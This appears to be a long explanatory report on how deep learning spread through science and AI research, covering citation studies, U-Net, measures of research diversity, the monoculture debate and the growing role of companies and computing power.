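The team also listed the five works that these documents cited most in each year from 2000 to 2018, which gave 18 different works. AlexNet had the most citations, 7,177, followed by a proof that neural networks can approximate almost any function, with 5,904. ResNet had the fewest, 2,160, so its lead over AlexNet is probably recent. Word2vec, which the study depended on, did not make the list.

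### Novelty in health research

Bianchini and colleagues then tested whether deep learning led health researchers to combine ideas in new ways. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper in their sample had cited together, and if papers in the next three years cited the pair together at least five more times. A paper scored higher if it had more of these new pairs and if the paired journals had less in common.

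The comparison covered 356,037 health papers from 2001 to 2015, of which 4,560 used deep learning by the team's definition. The deep learning papers scored 18.6% lower on novelty when the measure counted only pairs of health journals, but did not differ significantly when it included journals from all sciences. They also received 10.32% more citations, after adjustments for team size, number of references, the journal's standing and other factors, and their citation counts varied more.

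These results mostly concern older networks, not ResNet, which appeared only at the end of 2015. The team also tried removing papers that mentioned only "neural network" or "neural networks", which made up more than 70% of the deep learning papers. The remaining papers still had lower novelty and higher average citations.

### U-Net

*U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) turned a design for recognising photographs into a biology tool for outlining cells in microscope images. This task, called segmentation, requires a label for every pixel, whereas AlexNet gives one label for the whole picture. Pooling makes segmentation difficult because it discards information about position.

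The previous best method, from the Swiss laboratory that built DanNet, ran a network separately on the patch around each pixel. This was slow because neighbouring patches overlap almost completely. U-Net labels a large area in one pass.

U-Net has two halves, which form a U in a diagram. The first half, the contracting path, is an ordinary convolutional network. Each level has two 3 × 3 convolutions with ReLUs. Pooling then halves the width and height of the feature maps, and the next level has twice as many maps. After four rounds of pooling, the number of maps has grown from 64 to 1,024. The second half, the expanding path, doubles the width and height at each step and halves the number of maps. A final layer turns the last 64 maps into a score for each category at every pixel.

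At each level, a link copies the maps from the contracting path to the expanding path. The copied maps contain fine detail, while the maps from the level below contain information about a wider area. U-Net keeps both sets, whereas a residual connection would add them together. At the first step up, for example, U-Net joins 512 copied maps to 512 from below, and the next convolution learns how to combine all 1,024.

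The convolutions do not pad the edges of the image, so each 3 × 3 filter trims one pixel from every side. An input 572 pixels wide therefore gives an output 388 pixels wide. The network processes larger images in overlapping tiles and mirrors the image at its borders to supply the missing surroundings.

### Learning from 30 images

Ronneberger's team trained U-Net on 30 labelled images for one task, and on 35 and 20 partly labelled images for two others, compared with 1.2 million images for AlexNet. Each image provides more training examples in segmentation than in classification, because every labelled pixel is an example. Thirty images of 512 × 512 pixels contain about 7.9 million pixels, although neighbouring ones are very similar.

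The team also created altered copies by stretching the images. They moved the points of a coarse 3 × 3 grid at random, typically by around 10 pixels, and smoothly shifted the pixels in between. The copies were realistic because real tissue varies in much the same way.

Touching cells were another problem, because a small mistake in the gap between them merges two cells into one. The team therefore made errors in these gaps count for more in the loss. The additional weight for a pixel in the background is:

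10 × exp(−(d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub>)² ÷ 50)

Here d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> are a pixel's distances, in pixels, to the two nearest cells. A pixel that is two pixels from each cell gets extra weight of about 7.3, while one that is ten pixels from each gets almost none.

U-Net won two categories of a 2015 contest on cell images. The score was the area shared by the predicted and correct outlines, divided by the total area they cover. U-Net scored 92% on one set of images, compared with 83% for the runner-up, and 77.5% on the other, compared with 46%. On electron microscope images, it had the lowest error on one measure, but methods tailored to those images did better on another, and people did far better on both. Training took only 10 hours on one graphics card, and the team released the code and the trained networks.

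In the U-Net paper, Ronneberger and colleagues credit AlexNet with the breakthrough in training large convolutional networks, but a biologist who uses U-Net has little reason to cite AlexNet as well. AlexNet's citation count therefore probably understates its influence in biology and medicine.

### More citations and a narrower focus

Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined AI's effect on the natural sciences in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a 2024 preprint later published in *Nature*. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods.

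To find the papers that used AI, the researchers trained two copies of BERT, one on titles and one on abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers to check the program, which had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score is high only if a program finds most of the AI papers and wrongly includes few others. The program identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the sample. Many use older statistical methods, so the results are not only about deep learning.

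The AI papers received 98.7% more citations a year than the others, a much larger advantage than the 10.32% that Bianchini's team found in health research. The samples differ, and the 98.7% is a simple comparison of averages, while Bianchini's team adjusted for journal, subject and team size.

To measure the breadth of topics, Hao's team used a program that turns each paper into a vector of 768 numbers, much as word2vec does for words. The team drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, averaged their vectors to find the centre, and calculated:

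knowledge extent = distance from the centre to the farthest paper

They did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

Hao and colleagues summarise this as a 4.63% reduction in the "collective volume of scientific topics studied". They compared the spread of two groups of papers, using a measure that depends on the single most distant paper in each sample. They did not count topics or show that science as a whole covers fewer than it used to. AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly the papers were distributed.

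Some narrowing is likely in any group of papers that share a method, because they use the same vocabulary and cite the same works. Comparing papers that use AI with papers that share a different method, such as microscopy, would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI.

Hao's team also measured how often papers that cite the same work cite each other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them would give a rate of 20%. The rate was 22% lower for papers citing AI research. The team concludes that AI draws researchers to popular problems without leading them to build on one another's work.

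However, the papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of subjects than those citing other papers. Both results could simply mean that people in different fields use the same tools. A geologist and a radiologist who use the same network have little reason to cite each other.

### Did AI cause the differences?

The study cannot establish whether AI caused the advantage or the narrower range of topics, because scientists chose whether to use it. Those who did may already have had more money, better data or a more popular subject. Hao's team compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, which makes differences in early success a less likely explanation. But the comparison does not rule out differences that arose later, such as a large grant. AI use was also concentrated in areas with plenty of data, so data availability could explain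 both the use of AI and the narrower range of topics.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation, and say that a narrower focus may help researchers replicate results and find practical solutions. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), a blog post on the study, says that the narrowing is not necessarily bad and that the numbers depend heavily on context.

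### A research tool or a fashion?

Trišović and colleagues found that each field tended to choose models that suited its data, such as language models in linguistics and protein models in chemistry. Vision models still accounted for nearly half of all use in 2024, when language models dominated the news, and physicists used models that were six years old on average. These findings suggest that deep learning did not spread through the sciences mainly as a fashion.

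Many scientists also adapt the models they use. In medicine and physics, about 45% of the papers that adopted a foundation model trained it further. Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse*, studied open-access natural science papers from four publishers and found that 1,329 of the 1,833 papers that reused a trained model adapted it to a new task. The most common use was analysing experimental data, in 1,123 papers, while only 55 used a model to form a hypothesis. The study's counts are approximate, because a language model classified the papers and the team checked only 20 of its responses while developing its instructions.

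Fashion may still explain part of the spread. Bianchini and colleagues reject the idea that deep learning is a passing fad, but mention the risk that scientists adopt it because "everybody does". Papers that use AI are also cited more, which gives scientists another motive to adopt it, whether or not AI causes the extra citations. Scientists could also be using old models out of habit, since a familiar network is easier to justify to reviewers than a new one. Popularity does not make the results reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *Why an overreliance on AI-driven modelling is bad for science*, warn that AI could do more harm than good without clear procedures for catching errors.

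The best way to tell whether scientists need these models would be to check whether a simpler method could do the same job. The cell contest made this kind of comparison, and U-Net beat rival methods on the same images, once by more than 30 percentage points. The large studies of AI use show that many scientists adapt ResNets, but they did not make such comparisons, so they don't show how many of those scientists needed a ResNet.

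## Which approaches to AI lost ground, and did research narrow?

Deep learning took a growing share of AI research from several older approaches, but few of them disappeared. Symbolic AI, which uses rules and logical statements written by people, had already lost its central place by the early 2000s. Support vector machines, Bayesian models and hand-built features were still competitive when AlexNet appeared, but lost share afterwards. It is less clear whether research narrowed as a result, partly because some studies count topics and others count methods.

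### The methods before deep learning

Symbolic AI was the main approach from the 1950s to the late 1980s. Its best-known commercial products were expert systems, which chain if-then rules. One rule might be that a patient with a fever and a stiff neck may have meningitis, and another that anyone who may have meningitis needs a lumbar puncture. A user can trace how the program reached its conclusion, but experts have to supply every rule, including the obvious ones. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, retell the story of a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because it had no rule that only women get such diseases.

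A support vector machine learns from labelled examples. It treats each example as a point and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories. If one category has examples at 1 and 2 on a scale and the other has examples at 6 and 7, the boundary goes at 4, halfway between 2 and 6. The points at 1 and 7 make no difference. With more than one number per example, the boundary is the set of points *x* for which *w* · *x* + *b* = 0, and training looks for the shortest *w* that satisfies, for every example:

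y × (*w* · *x* + *b*) ≥ 1

Here *y* is 1 for one category and −1 for the other. The width of the gap is 2 divided by the length of *w*, so the shortest *w* gives the widest gap. In the example above, *w* is 0.5 and *b* is −2, which makes the gap 4. This kind of problem has a single best solution, and the program is certain to find it, whereas gradient descent in a neural network is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

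A Bayesian network stores the probability of each event given the events that directly influence it. Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, and the grass is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and 10% of other mornings. Seeing wet grass then raises the probability of rain from 20% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. With many events, a network takes much less work than a full table of probabilities. For 20 yes-or-no events, the table has more than a million entries, but the network needs no more than 80 if each event depends directly on at most two others. Bayesian networks and hidden Markov models are both graphical models. Hidden Markov models work out a hidden sequence, such as the words someone spoke, from a visible one, such as the recorded sounds.

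In computer vision, researchers usually combined a classifier with hand-built features, as AlexNet's rivals did in 2012.

According to Koch and Peterson, decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s, support vector machines from the mid-1990s, and a more flexible kind of Bayesian model in the 2000s. Because data and computing power were scarce, all of these methods were reasonably competitive in accuracy. Researchers could choose between them for other reasons, such as whether a person could understand the model's decisions.

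### Symbolic AI fell first

Symbolic AI began to lose ground in a contest 25 years before AlexNet's. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had funded much of the early AI research with few conditions. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed that teams compete for speech recognition money by transcribing recordings they had not heard before. The first competition, in 1987, set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The hidden Markov model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and money with making such contests the norm, which helped move the field from symbolic AI to machine learning.

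Word counts show the same shift. For *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Karen Hao, 2019), *MIT Technology Review* searched the abstracts of every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section up to November 2018. Of the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" were among those whose use fell most, while "data", "network" and "performance" were among those whose use rose most. Most of the move away from rule-based systems had happened by the early 2000s. Neural networks then competed with Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other methods until 2012, when neural networks' share of mentions began to climb well above the rest.

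The arXiv section goes back only to 1993 and contains a fraction of each year's research. It probably understates the growth of deep learning, because many deep learning papers go to arXiv's sections on machine learning, vision and language instead. The leading AI systems are still neural networks, nearly eight years after Karen Hao suggested that the deep learning era might soon end because a different technique had led in every decade.

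In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) found 27,656 publications in Web of Science that mention "artificial intelligence" and identified the 100 authors those publications cited most. They linked authors whom the same publications often cited together. A program that detects groups in networks split the authors into two clusters, which correspond to symbolic AI and to neural networks, or "connectionism". Publications on AI therefore tended to cite authors from one cluster or the other.

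Cardon and colleagues also compared the two camps over time, using a separate search for each. By February 2018, the search for neural networks found 106,278 publications and the one for symbolic AI found 65,522. These totals depend heavily on the search terms. "Minimax", one of the symbolic terms, is also common in statistics, and "artificial neural network" brings in many engineering papers that have little to do with AI as a field. Neither search includes support vector machines or Bayesian networks, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

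### Share and volume

A method can lose most of its share of a field without losing any researchers. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on support vector machines. If the field grows to 5,000 papers a year and still produces 100 on support vector machines, their share falls from 10% to 2%.

Koch and Peterson searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords related to five approaches, to estimate how many papers on each appeared over time. Papers on deep learning multiplied from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed about level. Koch and Peterson write that the other approaches "effectively faded away", but explain in a footnote that they mean a loss of relevance in a growing field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises the finding without the footnote and describes the other approaches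 as fading rapidly, which readers could easily take to mean that researchers stopped working on them.

In *Deep learning, deep change?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018) measured deep learning's growth across all computer science papers on arXiv. They used a program to find groups of words that tend to occur together, and counted a paper as deep learning if its abstract contained enough words from either of two such groups. Deep learning's share of papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. Most of the other 85% were on subjects that had never competed with deep learning.

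The deep learning papers also received more citations:

| | Deep learning papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 15,602 | 115,587 |
| Average year of publication | 2015.9 | 2013.6 |
| Citations per paper | 25.6 | 18.0 |
| Citations per paper per year | 6.2 | 2.5 |

The yearly citation rate for deep learning papers was about two and a half times that of the others. Part of the gap comes from comparing different subjects, since a paper on computer vision has far more potential readers than one on programming languages. But Klinger and colleagues also found that within most subjects, deep learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of all papers, and the difference grew over time. Unlike a high average, this result cannot be produced by a few very famous papers.

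Recent research outside computer science shows a similar pattern. *From inference to prediction* (2026) compared the growth of several techniques with that of all research in four broad domains. Deep learning has grown faster than total output in every domain since 2015. Logistic and linear regression, two standard statistical methods, have stagnated or grown more slowly than the literature, so their share of it has fallen even if the number of papers using them has risen.

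### Researchers who kept to their old topics

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed individual researchers through the rise of deep learning. It used 22,651 papers from NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) between 2003 and 2022, and identified 5,359 people who had published at either conference in the decade before deep learning took off.

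The team first compared the two conferences with the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which deep learning researchers founded in 2013. They extracted ten keywords from each abstract and measured how often each ICLR keyword appeared at the older conferences. The gap between ICLR and the older conferences shrank over the years, and the 50 topics that had been most distinctive of ICLR became more common at NeurIPS and ICML.

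Bao's team measured how closely researchers stuck to old topics by turning papers into vectors and scoring the similarity of each year's papers to the same person's earlier ones from 0 to 100. The average was about 41. Before 2013, this score had almost no relation to how well a person's papers were cited. From 2013, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about two percentile points lower among papers from the same conference and year, after adjusting for past performance and collaborators. It was also associated with about 0.3 more papers a year. Researchers who had been successful before the change adapted more slowly.

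The effect on citations is small, and the full statistical model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. The score also doesn't account for what people worked on. Someone who had studied neural networks since the 1990s would count as persistent, even though the field had moved towards their subject. The result therefore probably understates how much staying with the older methods reduced researchers' citations.

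### What remained in use

The papers on random forests and scikit-learn are both among *Nature*'s 25 most-cited of the century, and the random forests paper was still in the top ten for 2023. Scikit-learn includes support vector machines, so some of its citations come from work that used them.

These tools are still used because they suit a different kind of problem. A hospital's table of 2,000 patients, with 30 measurements for each, has no pixels from which to learn features and far too little data to train a large network from scratch. A random forest can learn from such a table in seconds on a laptop. *From inference to prediction* finds that logistic regression remains well established in medicine, where researchers often need to know how much each factor contributes to a risk. Koch and Peterson estimate that millions of data scientists and academics still use the methods developed before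 2012.

The change looks larger at leading conferences than in the field as a whole. Bao's team also examined 579,973 papers from the wider machine learning literature and found that they followed the rise of deep learning less closely than papers at NeurIPS and ICML did. An approach can therefore seem to be dying out at the conferences AI researchers watch most while thousands of people elsewhere still use it.

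Some older ideas have survived in deep learning systems. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, combined neural networks with tree search, a method from the symbolic era that explores possible sequences of moves.

### Three ways to measure diversity

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, made the most direct attempt to test whether AI research covers a smaller range of subjects than it used to. They downloaded 1.84 million arXiv papers published up to August 2020 and identified those on AI by starting with the four AI sections and adding papers from elsewhere that used similar terms. They then used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics and removed 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

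They then measured diversity in three ways. The simplest is balance, or how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher total means that research is more concentrated. The Rao-Stirling measure also takes account of how different the topics are:

diversity = the sum of p<sub>i</sub> × p<sub>j</sub> × d<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of topics

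Here p<sub>i</sub> and p<sub>j</sub> are the shares of two topics and d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them, which is small if the topics often appear in the same papers. The Weitzman measure arranges the topics in a tree, with similar ones on neighbouring branches, and adds up the distances at which the branches join. It does not weight topics by how many papers they have.

A made-up field with three topics shows how the measures differ. The distance between image recognition and video is 0.2, and theorem proving is 0.9 from both. Image recognition starts with a 40% share, video with 40% and theorem proving with 20%. Later, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%.

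| Measure | Theorem proving at 20% | Theorem proving at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration (higher is less diverse) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Rao-Stirling | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Weitzman | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The Rao-Stirling score halves because theorem proving, the topic that shrank, was unlike the others. The Weitzman score does not change, because theorem proving still exists.

On real data, balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, with another program for finding topics, and with an equal number of papers from each year. The results were generally similar, though some versions showed a decline after the plateau.

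On these measures, AI research covered a wider range of topics in 2020 than in 2012, and the evidence for a later fall is weak, so the question mark in the study's title is justified. Some accounts of the study are less careful. For example, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, cite it as documenting that AI research "has become focused on narrower themes in recent years".

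Research on vision, language, security, robotics and the social effects of AI grew rapidly. Topics typical of arXiv's artificial intelligence section, which leans towards symbolic methods, lost share. Statistical methods outside deep learning also lost a little. Security research grew partly because of deep learning itself, since tiny changes to an image can fool a neural network.

Klinger and colleagues point out that some diversity may have little value, for example if researchers keep using old methods because they lack the skills or equipment for new ones. Because the measures are relative, they may understate how many ideas a growing field explores.

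A more basic difficulty is that the range of topics and the range of methods can change independently. If researchers in medicine, robotics and security all switched to the same neural network, they would still cover a wide range of topics but use far fewer methods. Klinger's team could therefore be right that topic diversity plateaued, and Koch and Peterson could be right that one method became dominant.

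### The monoculture argument

Koch and Peterson call AI an "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with farmland that grows a single crop. They base the argument on archives, their count of papers, and 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. They accept that this monoculture has been very productive, but worry that it crowds out other approaches.

They trace the cause to benchmarks. Most benchmarks have a public leaderboard, so anyone can see which system is ahead. This settled arguments that had divided AI researchers for decades, but only by the standard of predictive accuracy. Earlier machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy improves with the number of training examples, which made it easy to see which methods learn well from little data. Tables of accuracy scores have largely replaced these graphs.

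When a paper needs the best score to be considered important, researchers have a strong reason to adjust the current best model. Koch and Peterson, quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, write that "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". Deep learning suited this system especially well because its scores improve reliably with more data and larger networks. The drawbacks include models that are hard to explain and use a lot of electricity.

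Lotfi and colleagues give examples of good ideas that benchmarks undervalued for a time. Support vector machines beat neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, and many researchers switched to them. Researchers had proposed neural networks for translation by 1997, but older statistical systems led the field until computing power, data and training methods improved. A new method can lose to one that researchers have spent years tuning, even if the new one has more potential.

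These examples also count against the argument. Neural networks survived years out of favour, and benchmarks eventually showed their worth. Lotfi's team also cites the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which made no claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, which accepted it anyway. But successful examples can't show how many promising ideas were lost, because an idea that nobody pursued leaves little evidence of what it might have achieved.

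Benchmarks may entrench the leading method, but they also let outsiders prove the experts wrong, provided their method's advantage shows up in the score. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma before 2012, and that its acceptance might have taken many more years without benchmarks such as ImageNet. Peer reviewers had been less open to it, as their rejection of LeCun's vision paper showed.

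The size of a method's advantage also matters. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that rankings can depend more on the choice of test set than on the methods, and that the random numbers used to start training can cause larger differences than the improvements that researchers report. This is a serious objection to much of the incremental work in conference proceedings, but it hardly affects AlexNet, whose lead was far larger.

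### "The Bitter Lesson"

The best-known case for the opposite view is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He argues that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the task.

Sutton's argument depends on computing getting steadily cheaper. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off, and the added complexity can make it harder to use more computation later. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those built around human understanding of the game. Sutton tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where learned features replaced hand-built ones. Sutton thinks learning and search are the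 two kinds of method that can keep scaling with computing power.

On this account, researchers converged on deep learning because it worked, and spreading their effort evenly over weaker methods would have been wasteful. Critics of monoculture agree with Sutton on much of the history. Koch and Peterson, for example, also say that deep learning won because it made better use of more data and computing power than other methods could. They disagree with Sutton about whether the resulting gains in accuracy should be the main measure of progress.

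The essay explains the decline of some approaches better than others. Expert systems and hand-built vision features relied on human knowledge, so their decline fits the argument well. Support vector machines and Bayesian networks learn from data, as neural networks do, so the essay explains their decline only if they make worse use of additional computing. There is a clear reason to think that support vector machines with curved boundaries do. Standard versions compare training examples in pairs, and ImageNet's 1.2 million training images form about 720 billion pairs. Versions with straight boundaries avoid these comparisons but need to be given good features.

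Which methods can use more computing power also depends on the chips that happen to exist. Klinger and colleagues discuss this idea, which the researcher Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery". Companies developed graphics cards for video games, and the cards turned out to suit neural networks. The networks' success then attracted money for more data, better chips and easier software, which made them even more attractive. A method that needed a different kind of chip might have had as much potential but never received the same support. Deep learning's success on the available hardware therefore doesn't show that it was the best possible method.

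There is better evidence that new subfields opened. Besides the growth in security and robotics, Karen Hao found a rapid rise in papers on reinforcement learning in the years before 2018. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, which covers 106,622 papers from 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024, found that AI's subfields increasingly draw on other disciplines and have developed different structures. For example, vision research is organised around tasks, while research on search engines and the web has the strongest ties to industry. However, the study compares citations, collaborations and authors, so subfields that differ on these measures could still share the same methods.

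### Evidence that would separate the two views

A direct test would give an abandoned method the same data, computing power and years of tuning that deep learning has had. Another loss would support Sutton, while catching up would make the method's decline look more like an accident of history. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan did something like this on a small scale for word embeddings. They applied word2vec's settings to older count-based methods, and most of word2vec's lead disappeared. The same outcome seems unlikely in image recognition, where hand-built systems had almost stopped improving by 2012. For large Bayesian models, the experiment would be expensive and nobody has much reason to pay for it.

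An easier test would use citations. Bao's team found that researchers who kept to their old topics were cited less from 2013, which could mean that their methods were worse or only that readers had lost interest. To distinguish the two, a study could compare citations of papers that reported equally good results on the same benchmark, some using deep learning and others not. If the deep learning papers were cited much more, that would suggest readers were following fashion.

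If researchers choose methods on merit, older methods should survive on problems where deep learning is not clearly more accurate, as random forests and logistic regression have. But most people who cite those methods apply them in other sciences. The monoculture argument is about the smaller group who invent methods, so the more relevant figure is the number of new alternatives to deep learning that AI researchers have proposed for such problems since 2012.

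Benchmarks could also score systems on other qualities, such as how many training examples or how much electricity they need to reach a given accuracy. Sutton's argument implies that large general methods would eventually lead on most of these too. If Koch and Peterson are right, other methods would win on some of them, and researchers would return to those methods once a win could get them published.

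## Did influence move to companies and to those with more computing power?

Companies have played a larger part in AI research since 2012, but they dominate large-model development far more than they dominate the most-cited papers. AlexNet, word2vec, GloVe and ResNet all took little computing power to train by today's standards.

### Where the authors worked

Two of the four methods came from universities, AlexNet from Toronto and GloVe from Stanford. The other two came from companies, word2vec from Google and ResNet from Microsoft Research's Beijing laboratory. The three researchers who developed AlexNet joined Google in 2013, when it bought their company.

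Five of the eight AI papers in *Nature*'s top 25 came mainly from universities or public institutes. They are AlexNet, random forests (Berkeley), ImageNet (Princeton), U-Net (Freiburg) and scikit-learn, led by the French public institute Inria. ResNet and the transformer came mainly from companies. The remaining paper is the 2015 review, and two of its three authors, LeCun and Hinton, held posts at both a company and a university.

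### What the training cost

The table shows the hardware and training times in the original papers. The word2vec and GloVe figures are for training on 6 billion words.

| Method | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Two graphics cards | 5 to 6 days |
| word2vec (skip-gram, 1,000 numbers per word) | About 125 processor cores | 2.5 days |
| GloVe (300 numbers per word) | One machine with 32 processor cores | About a day |
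| ResNet | Two graphics cards for CIFAR-10; not stated for ImageNet | Not stated |

AlexNet's graphics cards cost about $500 each, so a university group could afford them. ResNet needed more computing power. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in their second ResNet paper that a 200-layer network took about three weeks to train on eight graphics cards.

Counting arithmetic operations gives a fairer comparison than counting days, because hardware differs. Dive into Deep Learning estimates AlexNet's total by multiplying:

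1 billion multiplications per picture × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes ≈ 6.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations

The factor of 2 counts the addition that comes with each multiplication, and the factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus a backward pass that takes twice as much computation. The 152-layer ResNet uses 11.3 billion multiplications per picture, and its training processed up to 600,000 batches of 256 pictures. The same method gives about 10<sup>19</sup> operations for that training, or 16 times AlexNet's total.

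Both totals are tiny by today's standards. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that speed it would finish AlexNet's training in 11 minutes and the ResNet's in three hours, though real programs run well below full speed. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the world had the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. The report also notes that developers of leading language models have trained them for more than 100 days at a time.

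### Who publishes at the leading conferences

*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tested whether deep learning changed who publishes AI research. It used 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, and the other 47 were on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing, which deep learning had affected much less.

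The researchers treated AlexNet's 2012 victory as the start of an experiment. They used a statistical program and data from the other conferences to predict how many papers each group would have published at the AI conferences if deep learning had not taken off. The program selected the prediction that best matched the AI conferences' record before 2012. The estimated effect is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number.

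The table gives the average effect from 2012 to 2019, in papers per conference per year. The first column of results counts every paper with at least one author from the group. The second divides the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers.

| Group | Any author | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
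| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear effect | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear effect | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

A negative number means a group published fewer papers than predicted, though it may have published more than before. When credit for papers is divided, every group of universities outside the top 50 published fewer than predicted. The effect on technology companies grew from almost nothing at first to around 180 papers per conference in 2019. Companies outside the ten largest also published about 20 more papers per conference than predicted.

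Most of the companies' gain came from papers written with universities. Papers by companies alone rose by only 8 per conference, while joint papers rose by 41. About 26 of those 41 involved a top-50 university, and only 4 involved one ranked 301–500. Much of the leading universities' own gain therefore came from papers with company partners.

The main result passed several checks. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect when they applied the same method to software engineering conferences, or when they used 2009 as a false date for the change. The size of the gain for leading universities is less certain. With a different university ranking, the gain halved to 19 papers, and the loss for universities ranked 301–500 was no longer clear.

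Historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges in the United States had little presence at the AI conferences to begin with. Over 20 years, together they contributed to 3,173 papers there, fewer than Microsoft's 3,302.

### Was computing power the cause?

The conference figures show that deep learning favoured large companies and leading universities, but these have more money and better-known researchers as well as more computing power. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of computing power in two ways.

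They first compared the number of papers with OpenAI's estimates of how much computing the best-known AI models used each year. After 2012, a typical increase in computing use was associated with 29 more papers per conference from companies, 4 more from top-50 universities and fewer papers from universities ranked below 100.

This is weak evidence. The measure has one value per year, the same for everyone, so anything else that grew quickly in those years, such as salaries or commercial interest, would fit the data about as well. OpenAI also extrapolated some of the values. The one for 2019 is about 50 times the computing OpenAI later reported for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model.

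The second test examined the wording of abstracts from one large AI conference between 2012 and 2018. Papers from technology companies used terms such as "convolutional neural network" more often than university papers did. Papers from universities ranked 301–500 more often mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian methods and the cost of computation. This may reflect researchers without enough hardware keeping to methods that needed less of it. It could also reflect a shortage of people trained in deep learning, which Ahmed and Wahed describe as hard to learn without experienced colleagues.

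Costs had risen by then. One estimate put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play Go, at $35 million. By comparison, the annual budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, was $90 million.

### Papers, models and people

Ahmed and Wahed extended the work with Neil Thompson of MIT in a 2023 paper in the journal *Science*. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of deep learning. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* sets out the main figures:

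| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| New AI PhDs who went to companies | 21% (2004) | Nearly 70% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that came from companies | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks, out of 20, on which a company had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies' share of papers grew much more slowly than their share of large models. Even in 2020, most papers at these conferences had no company author. The 90% of best benchmark results credited to companies includes joint work with universities.

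Companies also hired eight times as many AI researchers away from American computer science faculties as in 2006. Researchers who stayed at universities had trouble getting hardware. In Canada, academic demand for graphics cards on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of that demand.

The researchers also report that companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021. They measure size by the number of weights, which they use as a stand-in for computing power. This can be a poor stand-in for image networks. AlexNet and the 152-layer ResNet both have about 60 million weights, but the ResNet needs roughly ten times as much computing per picture.

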